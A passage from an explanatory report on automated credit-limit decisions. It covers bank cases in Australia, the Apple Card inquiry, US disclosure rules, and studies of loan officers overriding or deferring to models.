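A customer's card use and repayment record often predicts default fairly well, but it does not show whether they lost their job last week or have just borrowed heavily elsewhere. The Australian test also applies to each customer, so a low average default rate does not satisfy it. Lenders may make fewer inquiries in simple cases, but Mason and Ravi (2018) point out in *Royal Commission*, a commentary from the law firm Allens, that lenders must still make some.

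ASIC found the problem in a 2014 review of card issuers' invitations to customers to raise their limits. ASIC (2016) announced that Westpac would start asking about income and employment, and would review past increases where the cardholder later got into financial difficulty. Westpac (2018) says it changed its forms and processes in March 2015 and finished compensating customers by February 2017.

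Westpac describes all A\$11.3 million of compensation as refunds, but ASIC (2018) divides it into about A\$3 million of refunded fees and interest and A\$8.3 million of waived card balances. Westpac might not have collected some of those balances even without the waiver.

### Commonwealth Bank's calculator entered zero for rent

Commonwealth Bank used an automated calculator to check whether applicants could afford a personal overdraft. Because of a programming error, the calculator replaced some applicants' declared housing costs with zero and their declared living costs with a benchmark that was sometimes far too low.

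Suppose an applicant earns A\$3,500 a month after tax and declares A\$1,500 in rent and A\$2,200 in living costs, which leaves them A\$200 short every month. If the calculator replaces the rent with zero and the living costs with a benchmark of A\$1,500, it shows A\$2,000 to spare. Some of the real customers had declared expenses greater than their income.

The error lasted from July 2011 to September 2015. According to ASIC's *CBA pays \$180,000 in penalties and will write off \$2.5 million* (2016), the bank approved 9,577 people it would otherwise have declined, and gave another 1,152 higher limits than it should have. The bank found the error in an internal review and reported it to ASIC, after ASIC had carried out surveillance.

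A senior executive, Clive van Horen, told the royal commission that the bank had several controls that would normally catch such errors. They missed this one for more than four years, and staff fixed it in 17 days once the bank found it, the Mandurah Mail reports. Commonwealth Bank (2016) said that the error affected fewer than 2% of its overdraft customers. The business grew from 120,000 customers in 2011 to 550,000 three years later, according to The New Daily's *Royal Commission* (2018).

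### An increase for a man who had told the bank he gambled

David Harris, a roofer, earned about A\$70,000 a year before overtime and had a Commonwealth Bank card with a limit of A\$27,100. On 21 October 2016 he phoned the bank about something else, and an employee told him he had conditional approval for a higher limit. Harris said that he had a gambling problem, that the bank could see it from his card, and that he would take the increase only after he had dealt with his gambling. The employee suggested that he decline it. The bank did not formally record what Harris had said, and it never reached the bank's credit decision systems.

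Ten days later the bank invited Harris to apply for a limit of A\$32,100, and on 1 December for one of A\$35,100. The second letter came with a pre-filled form on which he only had to tick boxes, including one to confirm that his job paid at least A\$106,000 a year. He ticked them, and on 20 January 2017 the bank approved the increase without asking anything else. Murphy (2020), the judge in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, took these facts from a statement agreed by both sides.

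Between 23 May and 20 June, Harris used the card to spend about A\$47,900 on gambling. By August he had missed a minimum payment on a balance of A\$35,707. He would have needed 137 years and 10 months to clear it by paying only the minimum.

Until then Harris had kept up his payments by working six or seven days a week, with help from gambling wins and a loan from his employer. Harris's increase would apparently have counted as a success by the six-month measure of late payment that Nubank uses to train nuFormer, since he was still paying in July. A model that processes individual transactions might well have detected the gambling, but if it had been trained only to predict default within six months, it might not have refused the increase because of it.

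Murphy traced the breach to one employee's failure to report the call and saw no evidence of systemic failure. But according to the judgment, the bank's procedures made no formal provision for customers who disclosed a gambling problem. That seems the more important cause, because the employee had no set way to pass the warning on. In the three months before Harris's increase, the bank approved 71,800 applications from customers it had already assessed as eligible to apply.

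The extra A\$8,000 let Harris gamble further beyond his means, though it did not start his gambling and ASIC did not suggest that it caused all his later spending. He complained twice in 2017, and the case became public when he gave evidence to the royal commission on 22 March 2018. The bank had by then agreed to forgive A\$11,000 of his debt, and it forgave another A\$13,090 six days after his evidence.

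### What the banks paid

| | Westpac card limits | Commonwealth Bank overdrafts | Commonwealth Bank and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | September 2012 to December 2014 | July 2011 to September 2015 | October 2016 to January 2017 |
| Scale | Over 180,000 increases; about 3,400 customers compensated | 10,729 customers | One customer |
| Penalty or similar payment | A\$1 million towards financial counselling and literacy | A\$180,000 | A\$150,000 |
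| Refunds and cancelled debt | A\$11.3 million | About A\$2.5 million | A\$24,090 |

The banks could not pass responsibility to their software, but they paid very different amounts for each mistake. The overdraft penalty was about A\$17 per wrong decision, compared with A\$150,000 in Harris's case. Different procedures explain much of the gap. ASIC issued four infringement notices over the overdrafts, and paying such a notice is not an admission of guilt. In Harris's case, the bank had admitted the breach, and a court set the penalty, which could have been up to A\$1.8 million per contravention.

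The court's penalty was also small for the bank, which made about that much every nine minutes on an annual profit of A\$8.6 billion. Murphy considered whether such a sum could deter anyone, and concluded that it was proportionate to a breach involving one customer and no senior managers. The bank had also probably lost money on the account. That reasoning works for one customer, but one faulty line of code can produce thousands of unintended breaches, and a penalty of A\$17 each gives a bank little financial reason to look for the fault. In the overdraft case, the bank lost far more from the debt it had to write off than from the penalty.

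### The ban on inviting customers to borrow more

Since 1 July 2018, Australian card issuers have not been allowed to invite customers to apply for a higher limit. An earlier law had restricted written invitations and let customers consent to receive them. The amending Act on the Federal Register of Legislation (2018) extends the ban to "any form of communication" and repeals the sections on consent. The ban also covers cards issued before it began, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

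Customers can still ask for a higher limit, and a model can still assess the request, but the Act made the assessment stricter. Lenders previously considered whether the customer could meet the minimum payments. They must now consider whether the customer could repay the entire limit within a period set by ASIC. For example, repaying Harris's limit of A\$35,100 over three years would take A\$975 a month before interest, while his minimum payment on a slightly larger balance was A\$699.

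The Act also requires banks to let customers request a lower limit online, and it bars banks from trying to talk them out of it.

The ban would have stopped the letters to Harris and the Westpac invitations, but not the overdraft error, which arose in applications and did not involve credit cards. The ban would also make a policy like Nubank's "low and grow" much harder to run.

If customers have to ask for more credit, those who do may be in greater difficulty than those a bank would have chosen, and some reliable customers will never think to ask. But a bank that invites a customer to borrow more is encouraging the decision as well as assessing it, and Harris's case shows how a bank's letter can undermine a customer's attempt to wait.

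Australia has been more permissive with buy-now-pay-later companies, which let shoppers pay in instalments. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, providers of low-cost credit can assess a customer once for a larger amount, then raise the limit in steps up to that amount within two years, according to another article on Mondaq. A customer who loses a job in the second year could therefore receive an increase based on old information, much as happened at Westpac.

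### Apple Card and the spouses with different limits

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in the United States in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. Customers could apply on an iPhone and start spending within minutes.

That November, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of a couple's property as shared. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. PaymentsJournal reports that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's and that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction". In the European Union, customers have a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

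Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that had made new cardholders wait six months before appealing. The bank raised the limits under intense publicity, so the increases do not prove that the first limits were wrong.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. It looked for disparate treatment (intentionally judging people by their sex or another protected characteristic) and disparate impact (a neutral policy that produces unequal results).

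For the second test, the Department used regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome. It did not publish its equation, but a simple version would be:

limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + …

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so b is the average difference between women and men who are otherwise alike. If b is close to zero, the lender gives similar people similar limits. The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of either kind of discrimination.

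This finding is strong evidence against the original accusation, but it does not mean that women and men received equal limits on average. Suppose a lender gives \$10,000 to everyone with a long credit history and \$3,000 to everyone with a short one. If 60% of the men but only 40% of the women have long histories, men average \$7,200 and women \$5,800, yet a regression that includes credit history would put b at zero. Whether this gap is acceptable depends on whether credit history is a fair and necessary way to predict repayment, which the regression does not test. The Department acknowledged that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination.

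In most of the couples who complained, the spouses had different credit scores. In some, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other only one. Sharing finances does not entitle spouses to the same terms, though many of them believed it did. Apple Card also did not let a cardholder add a spouse as an authorised user, so each spouse had to apply separately.

The Department's main criticisms concerned transparency and customer service. When the Department asked, Goldman Sachs could explain every complainant's result by factors such as debt, income and missed payments, so the model was not the "black box" that Hansson had suspected. But the bank had not given customers these explanations. The Department blamed this failure partly on pressure to launch by a particular date, and also criticised the six-month wait. Apple's website later described the data behind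 the decisions, and the companies started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify.

### When an American lender must give reasons

The Department wrote that the law requires lenders to explain only denials of credit, not the amount or terms they grant. That is broadly right for new cards, but the federal rule, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also covers several decisions about existing limits:

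| Decision | Must the lender give reasons? |
|---|---|
| Refusing a card | Yes |
| Refusing an increase the customer applied for | Yes |
| Cutting one customer's limit | Usually, but not if the customer agreed to it or it follows a default or inactivity |
| Cutting limits for nearly everyone with the same type of account | No |
| Granting less than the amount requested | Only if the customer does not accept the smaller amount |
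| Setting a low first limit when the customer requested no amount | No |
| Raising a limit | No |

The lender generally has 30 days to notify the customer, and must either state its main reasons or explain that the customer can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. The lender cannot simply say that the customer's score was too low or that the decision followed internal policy, so a bank that uses a complex model needs a way to identify what lowered a particular customer's result.

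An Apple Card customer who accepted a disappointing first limit had no right to an explanation unless they later applied for an increase and were refused. A six-month wait to apply therefore delayed the explanation too. A duty to explain refusals would not have helped Harris, because a lender does not have to explain an increase. American card issuers must separately consider a customer's ability to pay.

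The federal rules on discrimination have become less settled since the Apple Card investigation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from it. The proposal would keep the ban on intentional discrimination and the duty to give reasons. Its outcome determines whether a federal regulator could still apply the Department's second test in 2026, so lenders need to check the current regulation. New York separately bans discrimination in lending under state law.

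### Would people have caught the faults?

Case review could have caught the overdraft error with little work. If 2% of approvals were wrong, a random sample of 150 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would have had to compare the customer's application with the figures the calculator had used. Someone who looked only at the calculator's result would have seen a customer with plenty of spare money, and could easily have approved the overdraft out of automation bias.

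Monitoring defaults across the portfolio would have worked badly. If 4% of ordinary overdraft customers default, 12% of wrongly approved customers default, and 2% of all customers were wrongly approved, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 4.16%. Managers could easily attribute that to the business's rapid growth. Monitoring the inputs would have been much better, because counting the applicants with no housing costs might have exposed the error within weeks. Peter Kell, then ASIC's deputy chairman, similarly said that automated systems need ongoing monitoring to ensure that information enters them correctly.

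At Westpac, a reviewer would have noticed in the first file that the customer's income was missing. But if Orr was right, the bank had known about this gap since 2012, so finding it again would have achieved little unless the reviewer had the authority to stop the lending. The committee that discussed Archegos at Credit Suisse needed the same authority. Monitoring defaults might even have reassured Westpac, since the number of customers it compensated was only about 2% of the number of limit increases.

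No portfolio figure would have shown Harris's case. Case review might have helped, but only if the reviewer had read his card statements, because the file did not mention the phone call. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 71,800 applications would have taken nearly 40 full-time staff three months. It would have been far cheaper to give employees a way to record a gambling disclosure and to add a rule that blocked limit increases until someone had spoken to the customer. Harris had volunteered the kind of soft information that loan officers at BancaMia went out to collect.

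In the Apple Card case, the regulator's portfolio analysis found no unlawful pattern, and case reviews explained the individual limits. The main thing customers lacked was a quick way to request such a review. Customer requests are useful because customers often know things the bank does not, but people rarely complain that a limit is too high. Few of the 10,729 overdraft customers would have had reason to object when the bank approved them. To find limits that are too high, a bank has to select cases for review itself, including some that look normal.

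## A Chinese small-business lender that automated fully and then brought loan officers back

To catch bad limits in cases that look normal, a lender can have a person examine every case. A lender in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, now does this, but it previously let a model decide every application for more than two years. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the loan officers' overrides earned or cost. The lender approves lines of credit for small-business owners, who draw on them four times on average, so the decisions directly concern credit limits.

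### Why the officers came back

Loan officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the decisions with recommendations from the model. The lender hired these officers from other financial institutions rather than bringing back its earlier staff.

One reason for the change was a 24% cap on the interest rate this lender could charge. A lender can accept riskier borrowers by charging them more, but a cap limits how much more. Suppose money costs the lender 5%, and it recovers 60% of the principal when a borrower defaults. If a borrower has a 35% chance of default, the lender needs a rate of about 29% to break even, so under the cap the model has to recommend refusal. If an interview shows that the real chance is 20%, the lender can break even at about 16%.

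The other reason was competition from lenders pursuing the same small businesses. The company wanted to grow among owners for whom soft information probably matters more.

Competition looks like the more important reason in the 2024 data. The model's recommended rates averaged 18.15% and varied little, so few can have been close to the 24% cap. The cap may have mattered more for applicants whom both the model and the officer refused, but the data exclude them. Chen and colleagues do not report results from the fully automated years, so the return to loan officers is not evidence that the model had failed.

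The cap may soon be much lower. Regulators want micro-loan companies to cut borrowers' total costs to about 12% by the end of 2027, according to Caixin's *China Caps Borrowing Costs Charged by Micro-Loan Companies* (2026). If the rules cover this lender, it will have to charge less than the 14.5% average its officers set in 2024.

Under the current system, a customer officer helps the applicant fill in the form. The model combines the form with more than 20,000 other variables and recommends whether to approve the credit line. It also suggests the line's size, interest rate and term, even when it recommends refusal. The lender then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons.

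### Larger, cheaper and longer credit lines

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 of the 28,198 lines that the lender approved in 2024. They mainly left out lines with drawings that had not yet fallen due. The 24 officers in the sample were more generous than the model on all three terms:

| Average | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line (CNY) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
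| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (CNY) | 12,109 (hypothetical) | 13,153 |

The model had recommended refusing 61% of these lines. Officers also changed the amounts, approving at least five times what the model had suggested in a quarter of cases and cutting the amount by at least 10% in another quarter. The officers' limits varied much less between borrowers than the model's.

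Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned CNY 1,044 (8.6%) more per line than the model's recommendations would have. The average officer approved 792 lines in the year, so the gain was about CNY 827,000 per officer, which is probably well above the cost of employing one. But in about 43% of cases, the officer made the result worse, and the worst decisions lost more than the best ones gained. After Chen and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of results at each end, the results ranged from a loss of CNY 23.6 per CNY 100 drawn to a gain of CNY 11.4.

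### How much of the gain was volume

The profit under the model's recommendations is hypothetical, because borrowers received only the officers' terms. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues scaled down (or up) what each borrower actually drew:

hypothetical drawing = actual drawing × model's limit / officer's limit

They scaled the repayments in the same way and applied the model's interest rate. Where the model had recommended refusal, they assumed that the lender would have lent the model's suggested amount to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person would have repaid just as the actual borrower did.

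In Chen and colleagues' example, the officer's effect on profit depends on how much the borrower would have drawn under the model's limit. The model recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender earned 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn the same share of the model's limit, or 50,000, for a profit of 3,491, so the officer appears to have added 2,442. If the borrower had instead drawn the full 100,000 that the model's limit allowed, the profit would have been 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender 1,049.

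To defend the scaling, Chen and colleagues controlled for borrowers' characteristics and found that each extra yuan of limit was associated with 0.90 yuan of extra borrowing. This supports the idea that people borrow more when they can. But officers probably gave larger limits to people who had said they needed more money, which may explain part of the association.

The averages also suggest that the gain came from lending more. Officers approved lines about 27% larger, but profit rose by only 8.6%, so profit per 100 yuan of limit fell from about 9.5 yuan to 8.1. If the lender had kept the model's terms, raised every limit by 27% and earned the same profit per yuan, it would have made about CNY 15,400 per line, more than the officers did. This calculation is rough because larger limits might have caused more defaults, but the study's own estimate doesn't account for that risk either.

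A lender with spare money might reasonably accept a lower return on each yuan to lend more. On these figures, a lender with a fixed amount to lend would have done better to follow the model. Chen and colleagues discount the payments at the rate that Chinese banks charge one another. A small lender probably pays more to borrow, so the extra lending would be less profitable than it looks.

Liu (2026), who had earlier studied another Chinese lender, discussed the paper at a conference and found its assumption about defaults "most troubling". Chen and colleagues' method assumes that a borrower who defaults after an officer raises the limit would also have defaulted at the smaller limit. Suppose an officer raises a limit from 100,000 to 200,000, and the borrower draws it all, defaults and eventually repays only 60%. The lender loses 80,000. The method assumes that it would have lost 40,000 at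 the smaller limit, so the officer's decision appears to have cost 40,000. If the borrower would in fact have repaid 100,000 and earned the lender 10,000, the real cost was 90,000. The method therefore understates the damage from the most harmful overrides.

Chen and colleagues reply that their results are similar when they use only borrowers who did not default, defined in the study as never paying more than ten days late. But this sample excludes every case in which a higher limit caused a default. A better defence is that the lender almost always recovers the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender sues borrowers or presses their relatives and business contacts. The assumption about defaults may therefore distort the profit figure less than the assumption about drawings. However, that figure excludes the cost of collecting these debts and the distress that collection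 causes.

A small trial like the American car lender's, in which some of the model's recommendations took effect unchanged, would have settled most of this.

### Which changes helped

Chen and colleagues also examined when officers did better or worse than usual. They used the officers' written comments to identify soft information. One officer, for example, explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished, a reason that might be missing from a model's data.

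The table shows how each circumstance was related to the officers' gain, in yuan per 100 drawn, with the others held constant. The last column assumes that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model's limit, or the full limit if it was smaller than that amount, which removes most of the effect of volume. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 10% level.

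| Circumstance | Share of lines | Main estimate | Same drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family would help to repay | 13% | +0.36 | +0.13† |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.29 | +0.17† |
| Officer discussed business prospects | 14% | +0.18† | +0.10† |
| Client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +0.16 | +0.14 |
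| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.44 | −0.57 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.17 | −0.89 |
| Officer was behind on approvals | 41% | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Decision came close to a holiday | 5% | −0.34 | −0.02† |
| Decision came at a peak hour | 26% | −0.24 | −0.10† |
| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | 18% | −0.20† | −0.12† |

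Soft information seems to have helped a little, though the benefit depended partly on volume. Liu points out that the data include only approved lines, for which officers mostly recorded good news. If officers approved doubtful applicants only when they had heard something reassuring, the estimates may partly reflect whom they approved.

The evidence on agency problems is stronger because it holds in both columns. A shared home province did the most damage per case but was rare. Pressure to approve more lines did over four times as much damage in total, because it affected 41% of cases. The lender deliberately created some of this pressure by showing the officers' approvals in real time on a large screen. Remote customer officers were a problem because loan officers were supposed to visit customer officers to check that they were not misrepresenting applicants, and probably visited the distant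 ones less often.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results for borrowers with other loans to algorithm aversion. They argue that such cases are complicated and that officers should have known the model was better at them. One officer did claim to have "better judgement than the model". But an officer can misjudge a complicated case without distrusting the model, and asking to see a bank statement again may be ordinary caution. The data show where officers did badly more clearly than why. Fatigue is also an uncertain explanation, because Chen and colleagues infer it from the hour and the date.

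Together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, these circumstances explain only about 3% of the variation in results. The lender could use them to improve its procedures, but not to predict which overrides would turn out badly.

### Paying officers for quality as well as quantity

Until July 2024, the lender did not formally consider the quality of an officer's loans. It then began to give equal weight to the number of lines an officer approved and the default rate on lines from the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the first half of the year with the second, estimating the effect of each circumstance separately:

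| Circumstance | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Family would help to repay | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer discussed business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Decision at a peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

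The new policy apparently made officers less lenient towards people from home and better at using what they heard in interviews. It also seems to have made the pressure of falling behind more harmful, perhaps because officers still had to approve as many credit lines while worrying about each one. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once they had more to lose from a bad loan.

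These explanations are plausible but uncertain. At about the same time, the lender separated the loan department from the one that brought in applications, which could also have reduced favouritism. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the officers' overall gain rose or fell.

The new policy gave officers no particular reason to accept the model's good advice, because a default counted the same whether or not they had followed it. The lender could instead reward officers for beating the model's recommendation. But if it measured performance as Chen and colleagues do, officers could improve their results simply by approving larger limits.

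### Officers who mostly kept the model's figure

Officers at another Chinese company, which lends against cars that borrowers keep driving, made much smaller changes. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied two stages of the company's automation. From December 2017, officers could see an outside credit score but still decided what percentage of the car's value to lend. From June 2018, an algorithm proposed the percentage and officers could adjust it.

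Officers had been lending a smaller percentage of the car's value to people whose cars were registered in another city. The score did not change this gap, but the algorithm's proposal narrowed it by 2.3 percentage points, or about CNY 1,600 on a car worth CNY 70,000, according to one of the more cautious estimates in the working paper by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023). The difference in default rates between the two groups did not widen.

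A proposed figure evidently influenced these officers more than a score did. Their small adjustments are as ambiguous as any low override rate. The Zhejiang officers had more reason to depart from the model, since their employer had hired them partly to reach borrowers the model might misjudge.

### Suppliers with a slider

Researchers can avoid relying on hypothetical profits by randomly giving some lenders more freedom than others. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did this with 428 trade creditors, which are suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers all subscribed to Credit2B, a company that uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time and also recommends a credit line for each customer. Many suppliers needed Credit2B's report to get credit approved internally, which limited their freedom to depart from the recommendation.

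On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended credit line. Suppliers could move it up or down to reflect their private knowledge of the customer, which changed the figure in the report. The other suppliers still saw a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Before the experiment, the amount customers owed differed from the model's recommended credit line by about 51% on average in both groups. The difference then grew by 18 percentage points more in the group with the slider than in the group without it. The control group was therefore far from following the model's recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less discretion.

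Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and their total lending did not detectably change. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group. Their customers' scores at Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. Extra lending cannot explain these results, though it may explain those in Zhejiang.

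The improvement came mainly from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that had an account. Suppliers also departed further from the model for newer customers. They told Costello and colleagues that they researched new customers thoroughly, while the model had few past transactions to learn from. A bank might therefore do better to give staff more freedom with borrowers it has little data on than with all small businesses.

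Two months is short, and a customer with a larger line may pay on time at first because it has more room to borrow. Costello also sat on the advisory board of Credit2B. Even so, this is better evidence than the Zhejiang profit estimates that overrides can help, because the assignment was random.

Discretion worsened late payment among customers that many suppliers competed for. Suppliers may have accepted this risk to win sales, since orders rose by 68% more in the slider group. That figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that total credit did not change, and it relies partly on customers' own projections. It also covers each supplier's whole business, so Costello and colleagues could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers who paid late.

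The suppliers' motive still matters for judging overrides. Credit2B's model predicts late payment and leaves out the profit on a sale, so a supplier can sensibly exceed its recommendation for a valuable customer. A bank could require staff to record whether they raised a limit because they knew something about the borrower or because they wanted to keep the business. It could then check overrides based on knowledge of the borrower against repayments, and those made to keep business against the income they brought in.

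## Experiments on loan reviewers who see a machine's advice

A lender's records may show which overrides turned out well, but they seldom show why a reviewer accepted a bad recommendation. Researchers can get closer to the reason by controlling what reviewers see. They did this in four experiments, mainly with people who assess borrowers for a living. All four concern whom to lend to rather than how much, so they are relevant to credit limits only for what they reveal about reviewers.

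### How a reviewer comes to accept a wrong recommendation

Checking an accurate model is dull work that rarely turns up an error. Suppose a limit model errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each file catches 30% of its errors. The reviewer corrects one limit in every 67 files, or about one every 17 hours. If the bank improves the model until it errs in only 1% of cases, finding one error takes about 83 hours at the same catch rate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes a mathematical model in which people may put in less effort as an algorithm becomes more accurate, so a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall.

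Fear of blame can also push a reviewer towards agreement. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If both kinds of mistake cost the bank the same, the reviewer should override it. But managers may blame reviewers twice as much for a mistake made by overriding the model as for one made by following it. The expected blame is 0.8 for overriding (0.4 × 2) and 0.6 for agreeing (0.6 × 1), so a reviewer who wants to minimise blame will agree.

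Reviewers who see the model's figure before reading the file also have less reason to form their own view. In a trial at a Chinese environmental technology firm, buyers who saw an AI system's recommendations relied on them too heavily and put in less effort, which raised costs. The information-systems researcher Tian Lu summarises this unpublished trial on a web page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*.

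Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, such as by approving a limit of 30,000 that should have been 3,000. A reviewer may also miss a fault because the machine gave no warning, as happened when Commonwealth Bank's calculator entered zeros for rent. In the four experiments, reviewers with a machine's help got advice on every case, so the results cover only wrong advice. Faults that trigger no warning are the greater risk for a bank whose model sets most limits and refers the exceptions to reviewers.

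### Telling automation bias from justified trust

To tell whether reviewers who rarely override a model are careless or right, a bank needs to know how they would have decided without the advice. Here are invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| Share of decisions that are correct | Model is right (950 cases) | Model is wrong (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers working alone | 70% | 60% |
| Reviewers who see the model's advice | 97% | 30% |

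When the model is wrong, its advice lowers the reviewers' accuracy from 60% to 30%, a drop that measures automation bias. When the model is right, its advice raises their accuracy from 70% to 97%, which measures justified trust. Of 1,000 decisions, reviewers get 695 right alone and about 937 right with advice, while the model alone gets 950 right. The advice therefore helps these reviewers despite their automation bias, but they would make more correct decisions if they always followed it.

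Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, use a more general measure, which compares a person's reasoning with the correct use of probability. Written as odds, it is:

odds of repayment = odds from the file × (strength of the model's evidence)^α

The odds from the file include the usual repayment rate and whatever the reviewer knows beyond the model's score. A reviewer with α = 1 gives the score its proper weight. An α above 1 means the reviewer gives it too much weight (automation bias), and an α below 1 means too little.

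Suppose the odds of repayment based on the borrower's file are 6 to 1, but the model's score is four times as common among defaulters as among people who repay. The score is then evidence with a strength of ¼, so the correct odds are 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance of repayment. A reviewer with automation bias (α = 2) arrives at 27%, and one with α = 0.5 at 75%. If the bank approves anyone above 50%, the reviewer with automation bias wrongly refuses the loan.

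A reviewer who sees the same facts the model used can easily count them twice. If a low income has already reduced the model's score, the reviewer shouldn't mark the applicant down for it again.

These measures are harder to apply in a working bank, which can't knowingly give real customers bad scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American college that avoids this problem by using the fact that equally good models can disagree about the same person. A bank could show reviewers the score from one of two such models at random and see how far their decisions followed it. It would also need to record each stage of the decision. The registered plan for *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a trial with 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, is to record the officer's assessment, the AI system's assessment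 and the final action.

### When overrides do more harm than good

The reviewers in the invented example correct 30% of the model's 50 errors and wrongly override 3% of its 950 correct decisions, so they fix 15 decisions and introduce about 28 new errors. If all mistakes cost the same, the bank would be better off without the review, even though a 3% rate of wrongful overrides sounds low.

The highest rate of wrongful overrides at which review still breaks even is:

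break-even rate = catch rate × error rate / (1 − error rate) × cost ratio

The cost ratio is the cost of leaving an error in place divided by the cost of spoiling a correct decision. With equal costs, the break-even rate is 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 1.6%. For reviewers who catch 30% of errors, it changes as follows:

| Model's error rate | An error costs a fifth as much | Equal costs | An error costs five times as much |
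|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 37.5% |

If the model's error rate is 5% and reviewers wrongly override 3% of its correct decisions, the reviewers are worth having only if a missed error costs at least 1.9 times as much as a wrong override. That is likely when the model's errors are limits that are too high, because the bank can lose the money it lent, while wrongly cutting a limit costs it only some income. If the errors are mostly limits that are too low, the ratio may well be below 1.

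The bank must also pay for the reviewers' time. In the earlier card example, a limit increase earned 12. If wrongly blocking an increase costs 12 and missing an error costs 60, reviewing 1,000 cases gains the bank about 560. At 15 minutes a case, the review takes 250 hours and earns a little over 2 an hour. With amounts a thousand times larger, as in corporate lending, the same review would earn more than 2,000 an hour.

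Counting the overrides that helped or hurt is only a rough way to judge them, because an override can change a limit by a little or a lot. The officers in Zhejiang, for example, improved the result on average even though many of their decisions made it worse. A bank also has to define an error carefully, because a customer with a 4% probability of default may default even though the limit was sensible when it was set.

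### Disagreeing with the machine at the right time

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) report a field experiment in which evaluators beat the algorithm that advised them. The evaluators first decided on each loan application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had (limited or rich) and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

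The final decisions, both approvals and refusals, were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Seeing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when information was rich, but reduced it when information was limited.

Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from fairly few corrections. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed inconsistent. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to refuse a shopkeeper when most of the listed reasons favour approval. Seeing the reasons hardly changed how often people disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them judge when to disagree, so they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

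These evaluators stayed below the break-even rate for overrides. Those whose decision-making differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often but added no more value. A bank that hires independent-minded reviewers may therefore get more overrides without getting better limits.

### More information and an explanation

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, studied a similar question in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the shorter file contained 12 common facts, such as income and payment history. The longer one added another 60, including online shopping, spending on gaming cards, and visits to shopping malls and hospitals. Default rates fell sharply when the machine and people worked together on the longer file:

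| Who made the decisions | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the longer file | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the longer file | 5.2% |
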